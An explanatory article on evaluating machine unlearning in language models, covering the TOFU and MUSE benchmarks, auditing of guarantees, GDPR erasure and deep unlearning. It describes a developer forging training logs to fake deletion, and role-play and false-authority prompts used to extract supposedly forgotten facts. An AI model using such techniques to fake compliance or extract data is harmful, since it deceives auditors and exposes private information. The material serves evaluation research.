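Sarmasarkar and colleagues use membership inference to check the (ε, δ) guarantee itself, with δ set to 0. Their auditor randomly picks half the batches in a pool of data, trains a model on them and the retain set, and makes the model unlearn them. It then guesses from the resulting model which batches were picked, abstaining on any it is unsure about, and repeats the process many times. If ε is small, the guesses should be right about half the time, and the more often they are right, the larger ε must be.

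The auditor needs to control the training and also knows the model's starting parameters and the order of the data, so the test suits researchers and developers more than outsiders. Sarmasarkar and colleagues ran it on small images and on text by Shakespeare. For two certified methods, the audit found very small lower bounds on ε, which were consistent with the guarantees. For uncertified methods, including gradient ascent and further training on the retain set, the bounds often exceeded 50 or 60. Since e<sup>50</sup> is about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup>, a guarantee at that level rules out almost nothing. The good results for the certified methods are weaker evidence, because a low bound may only mean the auditor guessed badly.

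A strict comparison can also fail a model that never saw the data. Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026), in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, trained an image classifier and tried several ways of making it forget ten images. They also retrained it without those images, using a different batch size in one case and half as many training steps in another. When they compared these two models with a standard retrained model and allowed no difference, three of their four statistical tests rejected both every time.

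Even when it allowed a small difference (ε = 0.1), the test always rejected the model retrained with fewer steps, and it rejected the one retrained with a different batch size 40% of the time. It never rejected a model that had "forgotten" the images by training on random labels for them instead of being retrained without them.

Ribero and colleagues suggest testing instead whether the unlearned model is closer to the retrained model or to the original one. Both models that had actually been retrained without the data passed this test, as did the random-label method, while three other methods failed. They warn that the results do not rank the methods, because they used simplified versions. The test is also lenient, since a model that has moved slightly more than halfway towards the retrained one will pass and may still retain much of what it was meant to forget.

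### The TOFU benchmark

The best-known test of this kind for language models is TOFU, short for Task of Fictitious Unlearning. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to invent 200 authors and write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each, 4,000 in all. They specified each author's birthplace, year of birth, genre and parents' occupations because, in an earlier attempt, GPT-4 had given most authors birth years in the 1970s and filled their book titles with words like "echoes" and "whispers".

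The tester first trains an existing language model on all 200 invented authors, then tries to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. The starting model has no information about these authors, so the tester can produce a model that never saw the forgotten ones by training another copy of the starting model on only the remaining authors. This takes little time compared with training a language model from scratch.

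For each question about a forgotten author, the tester calculates a truth ratio. GPT-4 supplied a paraphrase of the correct answer and five false answers in the same form. The truth ratio is

R = (average of P(false answer | question)<sup>1/length</sup>) ÷ P(paraphrased correct answer | question)<sup>1/length</sup>

where P is the probability the model gives to the answer and length is the number of tokens in that answer. Taking this root turns each probability into an average per token, so that long answers are not at a disadvantage. Suppose a model gives "Ana Velde's birthplace is Tartu" an average of 0.8 per token, and the versions with other towns an average of 0.4. The ratio is 0.5, and the model clearly prefers the truth. A never-taught model has little reason to prefer any town, so its ratio would be closer to 1.

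Maini and colleagues use a paraphrase because training inflates the probability of the exact wording the model saw. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) shows that the comparison between the unlearned and never-taught models depends heavily on whether the tester uses the paraphrased or original answers.

The last step compares the unlearned model's truth ratios with those of the never-taught model, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For any value of the ratio, the tester works out what share of each model's questions fall at or below it. Plotting these shares gives one rising curve per model, its cumulative distribution. The test uses the largest vertical gap between the curves, G. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025) gives the formula that turns this gap into a p-value. With n questions for one model and m for the other,

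z = G √(nm/(n + m)),  p = 2(e<sup>−2z²</sup> − e<sup>−8z²</sup> + e<sup>−18z²</sup> − …)

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. TOFU calls it forget quality. A value near 1 means the curves almost coincide, and a value below 0.05 counts as a detectable difference.

When Maini and colleagues compared models that had and had not seen 20 of the fictitious authors, forget quality was about 2 × 10<sup>−19</sup>, so the test can detect untouched knowledge. They then tried four unlearning methods, including gradient ascent and gradient difference, on two models. With two authors to forget, no method reached a forget quality of 0.05. With more authors, some methods reached high values, but the resulting models were unusable and often wrote gibberish. TOFU therefore separately scores how well the model still answers other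 questions.

### What a high forget quality is worth

A low forget quality is good evidence that an unlearned model differs from one that never saw the data. A high value is much weaker evidence that the two match, because the test may have had too few questions to detect a difference.

The smallest TOFU task has 40 questions covering two authors. With 40 ratios from each model, z is about 4.47 times the gap between the two curves. A gap of 0.300 gives a p-value of 0.055 and passes, while the next possible gap, 0.325, gives 0.029 and fails. The curves can therefore differ by 30 percentage points without the test detecting a difference.

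Suppose the unlearned model still knows 12 of the 40 answers perfectly, and has exactly the same truth ratios as the never-taught model on the other 28. Those 12 questions can open a gap of at most 12/40, or 0.30, so the model passes. The same arithmetic for the larger tasks gives these limits:

| Authors to forget | Questions | Largest gap that passes | Answers a model could keep and still pass |
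|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 0.300 | 12 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.135 | 27 |
| 20 | 400 | 0.095 | 38 |

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) points out that forget quality measures how detectable a difference from a model that never saw the data is, not how large it is. Every method it compares scores worse at forgetting 10 authors than at forgetting two. The models may not have forgotten less well, since five times as many questions would expose a smaller difference. Scores from different TOFU tasks are therefore not comparable, and a developer who reports only the smallest task is reporting the easiest one to pass.

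Some recent results are strong even by this measure. *Nullify* (2026) reports a forget quality of 0.96 with 10 authors, which by the formula means the two curves were never more than about five percentage points apart. The model's truth ratios clustered just below 0.6 before unlearning and centred on 0.86 afterwards, compared with 0.90 for the never-taught model.

But Nullify changes activations while the model runs and leaves the parameters as they were, so anyone who can switch the method off can recover the original model. In its sample outputs, the model also declines to answer questions about the forgotten authors, whereas a model that was never taught about them would probably invent an answer. A user could notice that difference immediately, but the truth ratio does not measure it.

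Several unlearning methods scored above 0.91 for forget quality on the 40-question task in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), but more persistent questioning still recovered much of the information. A model can also answer like one that was never taught the facts, yet relearn them much faster.

TOFU tests a bigger deletion than the one Ana Velde wants, because the model has to forget everything about an author. Maini and colleagues left the removal of a single fact about a person for later work. A developer could adapt the method by comparing truth ratios for Velde's birthplace alone, but with only a handful of questions, the test would have almost no statistical power.

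### The same model from different data

Even a perfect match can't always show whether a model was trained on the data. For example, a model that stores only the average of its training numbers will store 4 whether it was trained on 2, 4 and 6 or just on 2 and 6. Nobody can tell from the finished model whether the number 4 was in the data, and removing that number requires no change to the model.

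Thudi and colleagues show that something similar can happen with neural networks. Each update to the parameters during training is an average over a small batch of examples, and a different batch can have almost the same average. Thudi and colleagues imagine a dishonest developer who has kept a log of every update and the batch behind it. The developer replaces each logged batch that contains the unwanted page with one that does not, but produces nearly the same update. From the log, it now appears that the model never used the page, although the developer has not changed any parameters.

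They compare this to a castle built from bricks borrowed from friends. If one friend wants a brick back and the builder has an identical, unused brick from another friend, the builder can return that one and leave the castle alone. They conclude that closeness to a retrained model's parameters cannot define unlearning, because the same parameters can count as both having learned from the data and not having learned from it. A developer can meaningfully claim only to have followed a particular procedure, and an auditor has to check that.

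Later work suggests that such forgeries are hard to carry out. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, studied existing methods, most of which draw many random batches and keep the one with the closest update. Repeating an honest training step on different hardware gives slightly different parameters because of rounding, but the forged batches produced errors that were often several orders of magnitude larger, so a checker who knew the normal size of rounding errors would catch them. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a randomly chosen example is extremely unlikely to work as a substitute unless someone has engineered the data for that purpose.

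These results make a falsified log less of a worry, but they still don't make it possible to read a model's history from its parameters. The checker in Suliman and colleagues' account recomputes steps from the complete log, which Ana Velde, or a regulator with only the finished model, could not do.

### Deleting data without the rest of the data

Many unlearning methods for language models, including gradient ascent and NPO in their basic forms, use only the trained model and the forget set. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) proves that no method limited to these two inputs can match retraining in every case.

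One of their examples is a program that learns a cut-off by storing the smallest number labelled "positive". Suppose one dataset has positives at 3, 5 and 9, and another has them at 3, 8 and 9. Both produce the same model, which stores 3. If someone asks to delete the 3, retraining without it would give 5 for the first dataset and 8 for the second. The unlearning program receives only the model and the deletion request, which are the same in both cases, so it can't determine whether the new cut-off should be 5 or 8.

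An unlearning algorithm could satisfy the formula by always returning the same useless model, so Radić and colleagues also require it to leave a model roughly unchanged when there is nothing to delete. They show that, under this requirement, no finite ε can hold for all datasets and deletion requests with a standard kind of linear classifier.

A developer can get round this by keeping the retained data or by storing more information in the model. Radić and colleagues calculate that, with 1,000 examples drawn from a million possible numbers, the ordinary cut-off program holds about 10 bits of information about its data. To handle any request to delete up to 100 examples, it would need on the order of 1,000 bits. A model built to forget on demand may therefore have to memorise more of its training data than an ordinary one, which is a drawback if the aim is privacy. The proof concerns guarantees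 that hold for every dataset, so it does not show that gradient ascent must fail on Ana Velde's pages.

Training order causes a related difficulty. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) trained several language models on the same four datasets, but moved the forget set to a different place in the sequence each time. They then applied identical unlearning to all of them. With gradient ascent on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the log probability of the unwanted responses fell by 14.9 when the forget set came first, but by only 2.9 when it came last.

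Yu and colleagues also prove, for a simple linear model, that gradient ascent drives two such models further apart with every step, so they cannot both end up close to the same retrained model. The argument is weaker if a developer would have retrained each model in its own original order, because there would then be two retrained models to match instead of one. Even so, someone who does not know how a model was trained cannot predict what these methods will do to it. The analysis excludes methods that also use the retain set.

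### When retraining misses the purpose

Even perfect retraining may not give people what they wanted. The developers of CommonCanvas, a model that generates images from text, trained it only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, so it never had Disney's own images of Mickey Mouse. Bogen and colleagues show that it still produces a recognisable Mickey Mouse when a user types the name, because the training data included people's personal photographs, some of which showed the character. The model meets the retraining standard, but Disney would probably not accept that it has nothing left to forget. Language models have the same problem, as the previous section showed with passages that models completed after retraining without them.

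Bogen and colleagues argue that retraining a model without an artist's work does not reliably show whether the work caused an output. If the retrained model still produces something very similar, they reject the argument a company might make in a copyright case that the work was not the cause, because copies and imitations of it may remain in the data. They are also wary of treating a changed output as proof that the work was the cause, because two models trained on identical data can produce different outputs.

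The standard also assumes that the forget set has already been chosen, though choosing it may be the hardest part. To remove Spiderman from an image model, a developer might delete the film stills but leave in photographs of children in Spiderman costumes. Deleting every image containing red and blue would work better, but it would also remove far too many unrelated images. Requests to remove personal data raise similar questions. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a person's request to remove pictures of them covers family photographs, or pictures in which the person is only in the background. Each choice of forget set gives a different retrained model, and a method that matches one of them may not match the others.

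For Ana Velde, the developer could delete only the pages that name her birthplace, or also the pages about her twin brother, Mart. If Mart's pages stay, the model may still be able to infer that Ana was born in Tartu. Deleting them would remove information that Mart might want to keep.

### What data-protection law requires

The GDPR's right to erasure (Article 17) applies when, for example, people withdraw their consent. Bogen and colleagues say that machine-learning researchers often take the right to cover trained models as well as the data behind them. On that reading, the law requires something close to the retraining standard, in that the company must remove the data's influence even if no one can extract the data from the model.

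Bogen and colleagues stress that this reading is still open to debate. They think destroying a whole model because one person objects would probably apply the article too broadly, since the model also depends on thousands of other people's data. A company that retrained instead could reduce the cost by handling requests in batches.

This reading of forgetting fits some complaints better than others. If Ana Velde objects that nobody asked her permission to train on her data, retraining without it resolves her complaint, even if the new model can still guess her birthplace from other people's data. Retraining may not resolve her complaint if she objects to strangers learning where she was born. The EU's highest court accepted suppression in a related setting in 2019, when it ruled that Google should remove certain results from the versions of its search engine for EU countries, without necessarily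 deleting the underlying data.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, focused on what people can obtain from a model. Under its Opinion 28/2024, from December 2024, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract that data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. An anonymous model would itself fall outside the GDPR. A data protection authority assessing a model must consider all the means that people are reasonably likely to use.

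The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about the same model. Suppose a developer uses NPO, and U-LiRA can still detect that Ana Velde's pages were once in the training data, but nobody can realistically get "Tartu" out of the model. The model fails the retraining standard. It would do better under the Board's approach, but it wouldn't automatically pass, because the opinion lists membership inference among the attacks a model should withstand.

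A model that has forgotten Ana Velde is still not anonymous if it reveals other people's details, and the company would remain bound by the GDPR. The opinion does not settle whether Article 17 would then require retraining. Under the opinion, though, when a company has unlawfully trained a model on personal data, an authority can order it to erase part of the dataset or, where that is not possible, the whole dataset or the model.

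## Answering questions about the information

The most direct way to test whether a model still holds Ana Velde's birthplace is to ask it where she was born. The answer doesn't have to match the publisher's wording, but the tester has to decide what counts as a good answer. This is hard because a model that never had the information might refuse, make something up or guess correctly.

### Writing the questions and scoring the answers

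Testers usually derive the questions from the forget set. In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) divided news articles and books into excerpts and had GPT-4 write questions and answers about each one. For example, one article reported that the MP Stuart McDonald had become treasurer of the Scottish National Party, and the question asks for his new position. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) instead used templates to generate 60,000 questions about 10,000 invented people, each with a birth city, an employer and other attributes.

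The easiest way to score an answer is to count the words it shares with a reference answer. The usual measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. In one common version, the score is twice the length of that series divided by the total number of words in the two texts. It ranges from 0 for texts with no words in common to 1 for identical texts.

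Suppose the reference is "Ana Velde was born in Tartu". The wrong answer "Ana Velde was born in Tallinn" shares five words with it and scores 10/12, or 0.83. The correct answer "Tartu" shares one word and scores 2/7, or 0.29, so this measure treats it as revealing far less than the wrong answer.

The same thing happens in real tests. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with NPO to forget that an invented novelist writes in English. The model then answered, "She mainly writes in English", which scored 0.20 because the reference was a longer sentence. A model trained with gradient ascent repeated the word "always" and scored 0, the best possible score. They explain the first result by the fact that probabilities must add up to 1. When training makes one sentence less likely, the lost probability goes mostly to other sentences that were already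 likely, and many of those are paraphrases.

A tester who can see the model's output probabilities can avoid comparing the words of its answers. In another experiment, Krishnan and colleagues made the open model OLMo-7B forget facts such as the capitals of countries. They asked it for each capital, and separately measured how much probability it gave to "True" and "False" when the prompt supplied the answer. For facts that appeared often in the training data, the model sometimes became much worse at naming the capital while its True/False score stayed at 99% or above.

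Alternatively, a second language model can read the question, the reference and the response, and judge how much of the information the response reveals. It can recognise paraphrases, but it also makes mistakes.

### MUSE and its three scores

MUSE has two collections of text, BBC news articles from after August 2023 and the *Harry Potter* books. Lee and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters on them and tried eight unlearning methods. They started from models that had not seen the texts, so they could also train a never-taught model for each collection.

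They use three scores to measure what the data's owner would want. Two of them measure word overlap on a scale from 0 to 100. The verbatim score is the overlap between the model's continuation of a passage and the real one, and the knowledge score is the average overlap between the model's answers and the reference answers.

The privacy-leakage score uses membership inference. For each article, the tester looks only at the tokens the model found least likely, since an unfamiliar text usually contains a few that the model rated as very improbable. The tester then calculates the AUC, which is here the chance that a random article from the forget set looks less familiar to the model than a random unseen article. The score is

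Privacy leakage = 100 × (AUC of the unlearned model − AUC of the never-taught model) ÷ AUC of the never-taught model

For the news articles, the never-taught model had an AUC of 0.47, close to chance. Before unlearning, the forget set nearly always looked more familiar than unseen articles, so the AUC was almost 0 and the score was close to −100. If unlearning makes the forget set look less familiar than unseen articles, the score is positive. For example, an AUC of 0.97 gives a score of about +106. Lee and colleagues accept scores between −5 and 5.

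The table shows some of their results for the news articles. The last column is the knowledge score on articles the model was supposed to keep.

| Model | Verbatim | Knowledge | Privacy leakage | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Never taught | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1 | 27.3 |
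| NPO with training on the retain set | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 |

After NPO with training on the retain set, the model recited less of the articles than the never-taught model did, but its knowledge score was much closer to the original model's. A tester who checked only for repetition would have concluded that NPO had worked. Gradient difference passed the tests of repetition and question answering, but an attacker could easily tell that the articles had been in the training data. Plain gradient ascent came close to passing every test, but it left the model unable to answer questions about any article.

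The contrast was even sharper for the *Harry Potter* books. One method, Who's Harry Potter, compares the original model with a copy given extra training on the books, then lowers the probability of the words that the extra training made more likely. It cut the verbatim score from 99.8 to 18.0, not far above the never-taught model's 14.3. The knowledge score fell only from 59.4 to 55.7, while the never-taught model scored 28.9.

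These results may reflect the settings as much as the methods. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (Cong, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the opposite pattern for NPO on the news articles, with 29.1 for verbatim and 32.9 for knowledge. Privacy leakage was still above 100. *GROM* (2026) reports that a newer method brought it down to −3.80, within the accepted range. But *EvoMU* (2026) warns that the underlying attack can give results that vary considerably between random samples of the data, so a narrow pass on one sample may not hold on another.

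The never-taught model had never seen the articles but still had a knowledge score of 33.1, because it could guess some answers and ordinary phrasing raises the word-overlap score. The other scores need to be compared with this baseline, since a model that had never read the news would not score 0.

### What a model should say after forgetting

Suppose that, before unlearning, a model answers "Tartu" 60% of the time when users ask where Ana Velde was born, "Tallinn" 10% of the time, and another place 30% of the time. The developer also has a never-taught model. Leaving aside anything it could work out from her brother's page, this model has no information about her birthplace except that she is Estonian. It guesses "Tallinn" 40% of the time, "Tartu" 20%, and another place 40%.

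An unlearned model that answers "Tartu" 20% of the time is then responding as though it had never been trained on the pages. In a sample of 100 answers, about 12 to 28 "Tartu" answers would be consistent with that rate.

A rate of 0% suggests that someone has altered the model. If a tester asked the never-taught model 20 times, it would have about a 1% chance (0.8<sup>20</sup>) of never answering "Tartu". The omission could also reveal the answer. A user who knows that Velde is Estonian and gets Tallinn, Narva and Pärnu, but never the country's second-largest city, has some reason to suspect Tartu.

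Cong and colleagues build their account of unlearning on this comparison. Write p<sub>D</sub>(y | q) for the probability that the original model gives answer y to question q, and p<sub>R</sub>(y | q) for the probability that a model trained only on the retain set would give it. The forget set's contribution to that answer is

Δ(y, q) = log p<sub>D</sub>(y | q) − log p<sub>R</sub>(y | q)

Unlearning should subtract only this amount from the original log probability. For Ana Velde, this means dividing the probability of "Tartu" by 3, multiplying that of "Tallinn" by 4, and raising those of the other towns by a third. They call this posterior correction because the resulting probabilities are what the model should predict given the remaining evidence.

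Most unlearning methods aim for something other than the answers a never-taught model would give. Some train the model to refuse, which is correct only if the never-taught model would refuse too. Others train it to give every answer equal probability, even when a never-taught model would have reason to prefer, say, an Estonian city to a Peruvian one. Gradient ascent and NPO lower the probability of the original answer, which is correct only if the never-taught model would hardly ever give it.

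Cong and colleagues prove a minimum error for this last approach. If the never-taught model gives some set of answers a total probability of ρ, and unlearning forces that total down to α or less, the total variation distance between the two models is at least ρ − α. This distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of answers. If the never-taught model would answer "Tartu" 20% of the time, forcing that rate to 0% therefore creates an error of at least 0.20. Suppressing only the original sentence avoids some of this error but leaves paraphrases such as "a native of Tartu".

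Only retraining would give the correct probabilities, so this method estimates the correction with two small helper models. One is trained on the forget set and similar retained examples, and the other on those retained examples alone. While the main model runs, the software subtracts the first helper's token scores from the main model's and adds the second's. The main model's parameters do not change, so the method only suppresses the information, however accurate the answers are.

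They tested their method on 232 questions, each about one forgotten TOFU author and one retained author. Before unlearning, the answers' word overlap with the forgotten information was 0.374. It was 0.282 for the retrained model and 0.245 for their method. They count a lower score as better, but by their own argument the target was 0.282, so their method overshot it.

### The case for refusing

A correct guess rate does little to help a user who receives a wrong answer. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) argue that a model asked about forgotten information should say it doesn't know, and keep saying so when users rephrase or repeat the question. They made models forget hazardous or harmful information, including information about Vioxx, a painkiller that left the market because of its heart risks. A model made up a description of the drug after RMU and produced repeated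 symbols after NPO.

Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning* that gibberish also makes it obvious that someone has applied unlearning, and that an attacker may still be able to extract the information.

Refusal to answer is not reliable evidence of forgetting, because developers can train it directly. Krishnan and colleagues trained models to answer "I don't know" to questions about some of their invented people. When the researchers instead gave the models the start of a biography, accuracy in completing it never fell below 98%. The training had changed little besides how the models answered questions.

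Refusals can also be unstable. Gu and colleagues applied RMU to a model and then trained it to say "I don't know". It refused 63.41% of questions about hazardous biology, but refused only 26.17% both the first time and when asked again. Their own method, which trains the model's activations towards the pattern they show during a refusal, raised the share refused both times to 45.42%, and to 63.00% when combined with a different unlearning method. They describe stable refusal as necessary but not sufficient for honest unlearning.

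When researchers added "I don't know" as a fifth option to multiple-choice questions, models that had undergone gradient ascent or NPO chose it very often. The models had learned to avoid the first four positions. They chose the fifth option about as often when it read "I like the weather in California," and when the researchers shuffled the options, NPO's rate of choosing "I don't know" dropped to 19.24%, roughly what random guessing would give.

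Refusing and guessing conflict less than they seem to, because developers can also train a model that was never taught the information to admit ignorance. If that model would say it doesn't know where Ana Velde was born, then refusing is also the right answer for the unlearned model on Cong and colleagues' account. A tester should compare the unlearned model with a never-taught model that has had the same training in when to refuse. For users, the best reply is probably "I don't know, though Velde is Estonian."

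### Asking the same question in other ways

A model may pass a test of forgetting with one wording of a question and fail with another. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which paraphrasing alone raised the scores of supposedly unlearned models tenfold.

Forget quality, the TOFU benchmark's main score, can improve while the model still answers questions about the information correctly, because it is calculated from probabilities and not from what the model writes. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* gives an example in which gradient ascent improved forget quality by many orders of magnitude, though the score remained low. The model still correctly said that an invented author's father was a florist and his mother was a game developer.

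Gupta and colleagues, from the University of Massachusetts and Microsoft, ran a larger test of the same weakness. They taught a Llama model with 3 billion parameters about all 200 TOFU authors and applied six unlearning methods. Two of these worked only through the prompt, and their forget quality fell to almost zero when there were more authors to forget. The other four, including NPO and RMU, changed the parameters and reached a forget quality between 0.765 and 0.999 with two authors to forget.

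The researchers then asked the four models the 40 questions about those two authors in eight different ways. Some versions reworded the question, while others gave the model a role, claimed special authority or asked it to complete a passage. A separate model wrote the questions and revised those that failed. A judging model scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the reference answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as leakage.

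On average, 72.8% of responses leaked after NPO and 84.3% after RMU, with the other two methods in between. The figure was 87.5% for what Gupta and colleagues call the unprotected base model, presumably the model before unlearning. Versions close to the plain question were enough to draw leakage 77.5% to 82.5% of the time, while multiple-choice versions drew the least, at 45% to 70%.

Some of the information had clearly survived. One model reproduced, word for word, a long sentence about how an invented author's parents had influenced his writing, which a model that had never been taught it could not have guessed. The percentages are harder to interpret, because the researchers did not ask such a model the same questions. Their main example of leakage is a model stating that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, and another is that he is male. Anyone could guess both from his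 name.

Revising a question after the model fails it, then asking again, makes a lucky guess more likely. If a model that was never taught the information gives the correct answer, "Tartu", 20% of the time, it has a 67% chance of giving it at least once in five independent attempts.

The study shows that these models had not forgotten everything, but without a never-taught model for comparison, it cannot show how much they had forgotten. If a never-taught model had scored 30%, the original model would have scored 57.5 percentage points higher, and 42.8 of those points, or about three-quarters, would have remained after NPO. If it had scored 70%, only 2.8 of 17.5 points, or 16%, would have remained.

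The scoring adds further uncertainty. One of the researchers checked ten responses without seeing the judge's scores and agreed with it on seven. In one disagreement, the response wrongly gave the occupations of Al-Kuwaiti's parents as architect and journalist, but the judge scored it 0.739, perhaps because the sentence closely resembled the reference. In another, the response wrongly described a novelist as a writer on computer programming and scored 0.213, just over the threshold. The judge also missed a real leak, which scored 0.190. The researchers picked the ten responses to cover a range of cases, so the audit can't be used to estimate the judge's error rate. But if a model that was never taught the information invented details, the judge could plausibly have counted those as leaks too.

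Gupta and colleagues also translated the 40 questions into seven languages, without the strategic wording. Only 33 of 1,116 responses, or 2.95%, counted as leakage. The rate was 10% in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. They measured leakage in this test by word overlap, with a threshold of 0.3, so the result is not comparable with the English one. They also don't report results for the model before unlearning, and it may never have answered these questions well in Hindi or Japanese.

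A low average doesn't rule out leaks in other languages. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) describes a model that had unlearned the same invented author in English. When asked about his awards in English, it made up a "Pearl of the Persia award", but when asked in French, it correctly named the Prix Goncourt.

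## Working the information out from what remains

A model that no longer answers "Tartu" to any question about Ana Velde's birthplace can still hold enough other facts for someone to work it out. A user who learns from the model where her twin brother, Mart, was born will probably guess that she was born there too.

A model retrained without Ana's pages has the same weakness. It would pass the tests in the last two sections and fail this one.

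### Deep unlearning

In 2024 a group of researchers proposed a stricter standard called deep unlearning. A model has deeply unlearned a fact only if the fact no longer follows from the other facts the model retains. The researchers write each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Ana Velde, twin, Mart Velde). They also need a set of rules, such as "if A's twin is B, and B was born in C, then A was born in C".

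Call the facts K and the rules R. The deductive closure, written Ω(K, R), is everything a tester can reach by applying the rules to the facts, adding the results and repeating until nothing new appears. If U is the set of facts the model has lost, it has deeply unlearned the target fact k when

k ∉ Ω(K∖U, R)

A model that has lost everything meets this condition, so the researchers also ask how little it could have lost. A minimal deep unlearning set is a set of facts whose loss puts the target out of reach, and from which nothing can be left out. Their example is a family of three:

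- Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross (the target).
- Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross.
- Wyatt Ross's father is Xavier Ross.

The target follows from the other two facts under the rule that a woman's husband's child is her child. The model therefore has to lose the target and at least one of the other facts. The two minimal sets are the target with the marriage, and the target with the fact of who Wyatt's father is. Losing all three facts would also work but is not necessary.

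Two scores measure how close a model has come. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the model has lost, using whichever minimal set M gives the highest share:

Recall = max<sub>M</sub> |U ∩ M| / |M|

If the model has lost only the target, it has lost one of the two facts in either set, and recall is 0.5. If it has also lost the marriage, recall is 1. Accuracy is the share of the facts outside the chosen set that the model still gets right. In this example, the only fact outside the set is that Xavier is Wyatt's father, so a model that has lost that fact as well has an accuracy of 0.

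A model can have a recall just below 1 and still retain enough to infer the target fact. Every member of a minimal set is necessary, so if the model has lost nine of the set's ten facts and nothing else, recall is 0.9 but anyone with the rules can still deduce the target.

### Forgetting one family relationship

The researchers tried this on 100 invented people, using 400 facts about family relationships, 300 about birth years, birthplaces and jobs, and 48 rules about families. They trained four models, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, until the models had memorised the facts. They then tried to make each model forget a single family relationship, and did this separately for 55 relationships.

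They used gradient ascent, NPO, Who's Harry Potter and task vectors. The last method trains a copy of the model on the target fact until the copy overfits to it, then subtracts the resulting change in parameters from the original model.

No method averaged 0.8 on both recall and accuracy. Gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B came closest. Its recall averaged 0.75 when accuracy had to be at least 0.8, and its accuracy averaged 0.77 when recall had to be at least 0.8. Even an accuracy of 0.8 means losing roughly 140 of 700 facts to forget one.

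Most of the damage was to facts closely related to the target. When gradient ascent reached the required recall, the two Llama models retained more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships. The same method could remove the target alone with little loss of accuracy, so the large loss came from also trying to remove the facts that supported it.

These models are small and old, and the two larger ones generally did better than the two smaller ones. The dataset is still in use. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) uses a version called Eval-DU, with 862 facts about 100 people, to study forgetting 100 facts at once.

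Recall is difficult to calculate. Forgetting one relationship in this dataset can require losing more than ten facts, and there are often many ways to choose them. Finding the best choice can be NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. For instance, if each derivation of the target uses two facts, finding the smallest set of facts whose removal breaks every derivation is an NP-hard problem called vertex cover.

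The researchers used an approximate search, which found between 6 and 17 minimal sets for more than half of the targets. The reported recall may be somewhat too low, because the search could have missed the set that best matched what a model had lost.

The choice of rules matters more. The rule about Camila fails for stepfamilies, because Xavier could have had Wyatt with someone else. The rules also cover only family relationships, although the researchers usually gave children the same birthplace as a parent. A model could lose someone's birthplace, keep the parents' birthplaces, and still pass, even though anyone who noticed the pattern could make a good guess at the birthplace from theirs.

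### Evidence that falls short of proof

Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, dropped the fixed rules for this reason. In their example, a model should forget who runs a company but still has the information that a certain person oversees operations, attends board meetings and signs executive decisions. None of these facts alone proves that this person is the chief executive, but together they make it likely.

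Their test uses YAGO3-10, a database of more than a million facts drawn largely from Wikipedia and Wikidata:

1. Choose 200 facts from the database that the model confidently accepts.
2. Ask the model about related facts, with "Yes", "No" and "Unknown" as the possible answers. Keep the ones it accepts if they form a chain of at most three steps starting from the target's subject.
3. Give the target and these supporting facts to a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, which scores from 0 to 5 how firmly the target follows from them.
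4. Apply unlearning and repeat the last two steps. The effectiveness of unlearning is the share of the original score that has gone.

The second step includes facts the model is only partly confident in. Wei and colleagues measure its uncertainty by the entropy of the three answer probabilities and allow up to 1 bit, the entropy of an even split between "Yes" and one other answer. When they required more confidence, they found less supporting evidence, and unlearning looked more effective. A tester who ignores uncertain answers may therefore miss information that can still be inferred.

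They applied five unlearning methods to two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. In most settings, effectiveness was at least 20% lower when the judge saw the supporting facts than when the test considered only the target, and in more than half it was over 30% lower. The score for one version of NPO fell from 0.181 to 0.010.

Those percentages are easy to misread, because many of the methods had barely removed the target. One method's score fell by 74%, but only from 0.027 to 0.007. The highest-scoring methods usually damaged the model heavily. One that scored 0.904 left only 17.5% of the model's answers about neighbouring facts unchanged. There was at least one exception, a version of NPO that scored 0.585 and left 93.6% of those answers unchanged.

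In one case, the model had to forget that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place, an office complex in Toronto. Unlearning made it very unsure of this, raising its entropy from 0.252 to 1.127. But it still accepted that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties, and that this company owns Brookfield Place. The judge could infer the forgotten fact from these two statements.

This hints at the answer but doesn't prove it, since the architects might have worked on the company's other buildings instead. The judge was also given the target, which makes the connection easier to see. Someone who asks an open question about who designed Brookfield Place has to find the right supporting facts first.

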